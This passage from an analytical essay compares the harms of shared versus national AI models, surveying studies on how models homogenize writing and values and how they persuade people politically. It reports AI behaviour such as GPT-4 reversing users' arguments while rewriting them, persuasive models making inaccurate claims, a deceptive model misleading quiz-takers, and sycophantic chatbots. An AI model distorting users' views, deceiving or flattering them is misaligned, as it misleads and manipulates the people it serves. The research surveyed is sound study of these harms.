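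A stronger criterion is that most people should still hold a value after hearing others criticise it, at a time when they could reject it without punishment. Public loyalty to the ruling party failed this test in much of Eastern Europe in 1989. Secularism in eastern Germany passed it, since the region is still one of the least religious in Europe more than three decades after the fall of the Communist government, which had discouraged religion for forty years. It seems right to call that secularism the people's own by now, even though a dictatorship promoted it.

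However, a majority's belief can pass this test even if the people it burdens reject it. Suppose 70% of a country's people believe that daughters should give up work to care for their parents, and years of open argument don't change this. If most daughters disagree, the belief is the view of only part of the nation. It is more reasonable to call a value national if the people it burdens also accept it, and researchers can check this only if they report results by group.

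Developers in countries where open dissent is illegal can't observe it, so they need indirect evidence. They could check whether the government's opponents, including those in exile, share a given value. Exiles aren't typical citizens, but they have little reason to repeat the official line. For example, Kremlin supporters and exiled Russian journalists can both honour the people who died in the siege of Leningrad while disagreeing about the invasion of Ukraine. Honouring those dead doesn't depend on the government's message, but a filter that deletes Russian text by subject, as Tilde's did to keep out propaganda, can't separate the two.

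Critics can object that free societies shape opinion too. Parents, schools, churches, advertisers and newspaper owners all influence what people value, and if outside influence disqualified a value, no one's values would count. People in free countries also hide their views. Lomasky's examples include the scarcity of open opposition to affirmative action in the United States.

The difference is one of degree, as the objection says, but it still matters. An American who opposed affirmative action might lose friends or even a job, while a Chinese citizen who campaigns against the Communist Party can go to prison. Free countries also have ways to find out what people have been hiding. In 1996, a year after Kuran's book came out, Californians voted by secret ballot to end affirmative action in the state's public universities and public employment. American developers still aren't entitled to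 treat their own defaults as the values of Americans, let alone of everyone else. They would have to pass the same test, and their raters may also hide unpopular opinions.

A harder objection is that the criterion favours liberal societies by making open criticism the test. Some religious communities restrict blasphemy because they think a faith needs protection from ridicule, and their values may well be sincere. Rawls would treat a people as decent without requiring full freedom of speech. If a value fails the test, outsiders and the government itself can't tell how many people hold it, but this doesn't show that the value is false or that people secretly reject it. A Qatari ministry could reduce that uncertainty without allowing every kind of criticism, for instance by letting independent researchers run anonymous surveys and publish how the answers differ between fathers and daughters.

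## What one model or many does to people's views

People everywhere may come to write and think alike if they use the same few models, but if each country uses its own, people in different countries may lose the common facts they need to argue with each other. Researchers have tested parts of both worries on people, but they have mostly studied sameness through writing and division through political persuasion, so it's hard to compare the size of the two harms.

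### Writing with an American assistant

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English. Three were about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while the rest saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

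The researchers compared the texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with the same embedding have a similarity of 1. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The suggestions also made it harder for a simple program to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60% on the emails, which don't mention dishes or festivals that would give the writer away.

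With AI suggestions, Indian writing moved further towards unaided American writing than American writing moved towards unaided Indian writing. One Indian who wrote unaided described cooking biryani in the Malabar style with nutmeg and eating it with lemon pickle. Another, who accepted suggestions, praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

The effect is less certain than the paper's statistics imply, because the tests treat 6,960 pairs of texts as independent even though they came from only 118 people. There is also little sign that anyone's tastes changed. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with AI suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who wrote without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

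A model can also change what someone argues. For Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Indians and Americans commented on online discussions of same-sex marriage and Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote their comments to be more constructive. The researchers then labelled the values that each passage appealed to, in 336 pairs of comments:

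| Value | Share in people's comments | Share in the rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and tolerance | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| Other people's welfare | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The instructions included the writer's nationality and position. Even so, when GPT-4 changed the values in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, it also moved the position towards neutrality or support in 91% of cases. One Indian had written that gay marriage would affect the country's heritage and culture, and GPT-4 changed this to say that legalising it wouldn't necessarily affect either. Some softening was to be expected because the instructions called for balance and mutual understanding, but that doesn't excuse reversing the argument.

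Readers in both countries chose the rewrite over the original as closer to their own values about 60% of the time, although American opponents of same-sex marriage chose the original 57% of the time.

A national model wouldn't necessarily have treated these writers better. People's position on same-sex marriage was a better predictor than their nationality of how much they appealed to tradition. Among the Indians who wrote the first set of comments, 44% opposed same-sex marriage and 27% supported it. A model tuned to traditional Indian values would have suited the opponents, but it might have rewritten the supporters' arguments just as GPT-4 rewrote the opponents'.

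### How alike the models' answers are

Both experiments used OpenAI models, so they don't show whether a different company's model would have preserved more variety. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests from real conversations to 25 models, 50 times each. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from China's DeepSeek-V3 were almost as similar to GPT-4o's (0.81) as to those of Qwen-Max, another Chinese model (0.82). When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

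These similarity scores exaggerate the problem, because any two descriptions of the same phone case will have a lot in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, which is about the bottom of the range found between different models. But pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. The river metaphor also appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. Neither team collected metaphors from people, who may also favor the river.

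*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) did compare models with people, though on values rather than ideas. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose between answers that expressed different values. One answer might comfort a grieving person by appealing to her faith, and another by reminding her that healing takes time.

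The researchers scored these choices on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. They then had 21 models answer the same requests freely. In English, almost all the models' scores were secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

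In all five countries, substantial numbers of people preferred each of the four combinations of values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) supports this using a different set of ten values. It sorts people into five types, such as curious or authority-minded, and finds that countries differ mainly in how many people of each type they have. The models cluster at one edge of the human range, more tightly than any human population.

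Building more national models may not widen that cluster much. Agarwal and colleagues, who trained Llama on survey answers, cite research in which regional models were often "fluent but foreign", meaning that their answers were in the local language but reflected American values. Models are less alike on politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users to question assistants and found that they behaved very differently from one another on contested issues, including abortion and Catalan independence.

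### How far a conversation moves opinions

Differences in models' political answers matter more if those answers change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their view, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, they moved opinion by about 9 points in a typical setup and by an estimated 16 in the most persuasive one.

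These experiments give some support to critics of national models, who argue that a chatbot would influence people more than a state newspaper does. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%.

A government wouldn't need a leading model to persuade people, either. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small Llama model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a 2024 version of GPT-4o. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than human experts, in a comparison that included four world champion debaters.

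The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the most persuasive setup, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16%. But telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. So a state could probably win people over with carefully selected true facts, which would be harder to expose than lies.

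False claims can persuade people too, at least on subjects they don't care much about. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people who discussed quiz questions with a deceptive DeepSeek model got 57.8% right, compared with 75.3% in the control group. Someone with strong views on a recent war might be harder to fool. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, moderates seemed most open to a chatbot's arguments, while some people with extreme views became more entrenched.

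These results may overstate what happens in daily life. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would have long, fact-filled political conversations with a model unless they were paid.

### Models that favour a government

No published experiment seems to have measured how people's views change after they use a model that a government built or tuned in its own favour. The closest is *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), which tested whether people resist a model they think is foreign. 403 American adults debated either government surveillance or the claim that social media makes people stupid. Half thought they were talking to an American model called DiscoveryAI, and half to a Chinese one called ZhengheAI. Both were GPT-4o, told to argue against the participant's opinion.

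Participants initially trusted the Chinese model's intentions less, but the study detected no difference in how much the models changed their views. On average, participants moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the model's position. Neither topic directly involved China's interests, so Americans might be more guarded if a Chinese chatbot brought up Taiwan. Still, knowing where a model comes from may do less to protect people from its influence than one would expect.

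Warning people that a model may be set up to persuade them works better than a label such as "Chinese". In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of 3,208 Americans that developers or others can prompt models to persuade and that models may present only one side. People who got this warning changed their opinions about 48% less, and their trust in AI generally did not fall significantly. Telling them which side the model would argue for as well had no measurable further effect. The label may have helped less because readers must infer from it that the model might be used to persuade them. A state that wanted its model to persuade people would have little reason to display such a warning.

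Any slant in a national model would usually reach people through help with tasks such as homework and letters, rather than through open argument. Slanted help can also change opinions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated assistant moved towards its views. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards personal concerns.

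Nobody has yet measured what happens to a population that mainly uses a national model for years, and short experiments can't show this. In Hackenburg's study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Suppose a citizen has one slanted conversation a month, and each moves her view 10 points, of which 4 remain a month later. A month after the twelfth conversation, she will be about 7 points from her original view if the effect keeps fading at that rate, or 48 points away if the 4 points from each conversation never fade. Real people would probably be somewhere in between, since they also hear from friends and newspapers and may grow tired of the subject. A good study would follow pupils for several years, comparing schools that adopted a national model with similar schools that used a foreign one.

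### Comparing the two harms

The evidence that shared models make people more alike is closer to ordinary life, because millions of people already accept suggestions from the same few models. The measured effects are mostly modest, and they can occur even if every answer is true. People could lose variety, such as the Malabar recipe or the argument from tradition, without any of them noticing. An Indian user who wants to keep her own argument can still reject a suggestion or tell the model not to change her point.

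Division requires more things to go wrong, starting with a government controlling the model. But if they all do, the damage is greater, since people may support a war or refuse a settlement because of a false belief. The people who would suffer most may live in another country and never have used the model. Users are also less able to correct the slant, because the government that slants one model can block the others.

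So division over facts seems more harmful than people's views becoming alike, but less likely. A country could easily have both problems if its model gave the same advice about fathers and careers as other countries' models but a different account of the last war.

### Variety that reaches the reader

Supporters of national models often defend them as a source of variety. But a world with many different models can be one in which each person reads a single view. Suppose that ten countries each have their own account of a war:

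| Arrangement | Accounts available in the world | Accounts each reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ten national models, and people use only their own | 10 | 1 |
| One shared model that gives a single account | 1 | 1 |
| One shared model that sets out the three main accounts | 3 | 3 |
| Ten national models, and people consult three | 10 | Up to 3 |

The first arrangement has the most variety across models, but a reader sees no more of it than in the second. A pupil with one of the ten models on her school laptop would miss much of what a historian could learn by comparing them all. The last row includes "up to" because two of the three models may repeat the same account.

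Readers can consult three models only if they have access to all three. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) notes that nearly all Western models are inaccessible to people in China. Foreign models remain popular in Russia. There is little data on which models people use, and there seems to be none on how many people ask more than one model the same question.

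A second model can be useful even if it comes from the same country as the first. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States for authoritarian answers and found no more of them in models from authoritarian countries. The paper suggests that people who rely mainly on one provider may be affected much more than others. However, all the questions were in English, and a foreign model may be the only real alternative where a government controls every domestic provider.

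Most people won't compare models even if they can, so it would help if one model offered several views. Zhang and colleagues found an easy way to get them. When they collected four separate answers from the same model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When they asked for four answers representing diverse values in a single request, the figure rose to 60%. Training other models on sets made this way, all from one model, also taught them people's differing preferences better than training on answers from 21 models. People who want a variety of views may find that how they ask matters more than how many models exist.

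*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes building several perspectives into chatbots, but cites evidence that people may not choose such a product. Flattering chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do, and users trust and prefer them. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build chatbots that agree with users instead of showing them several perspectives. When a government's own record is in question, it has a political reason to avoid both.

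Visible sources would help even people who use a single model. Suppose a persuasive model makes 22 claims and 30% of them are false. Someone who used the links to check three random claims properly would find at least one false claim about two times in three. Links are less useful when the model gives a one-sided selection of true facts, but they can still help readers notice it. If every source on the sinking of a fishing boat belongs to the government whose patrol boat sank it, a reader can see that she has heard only one side.
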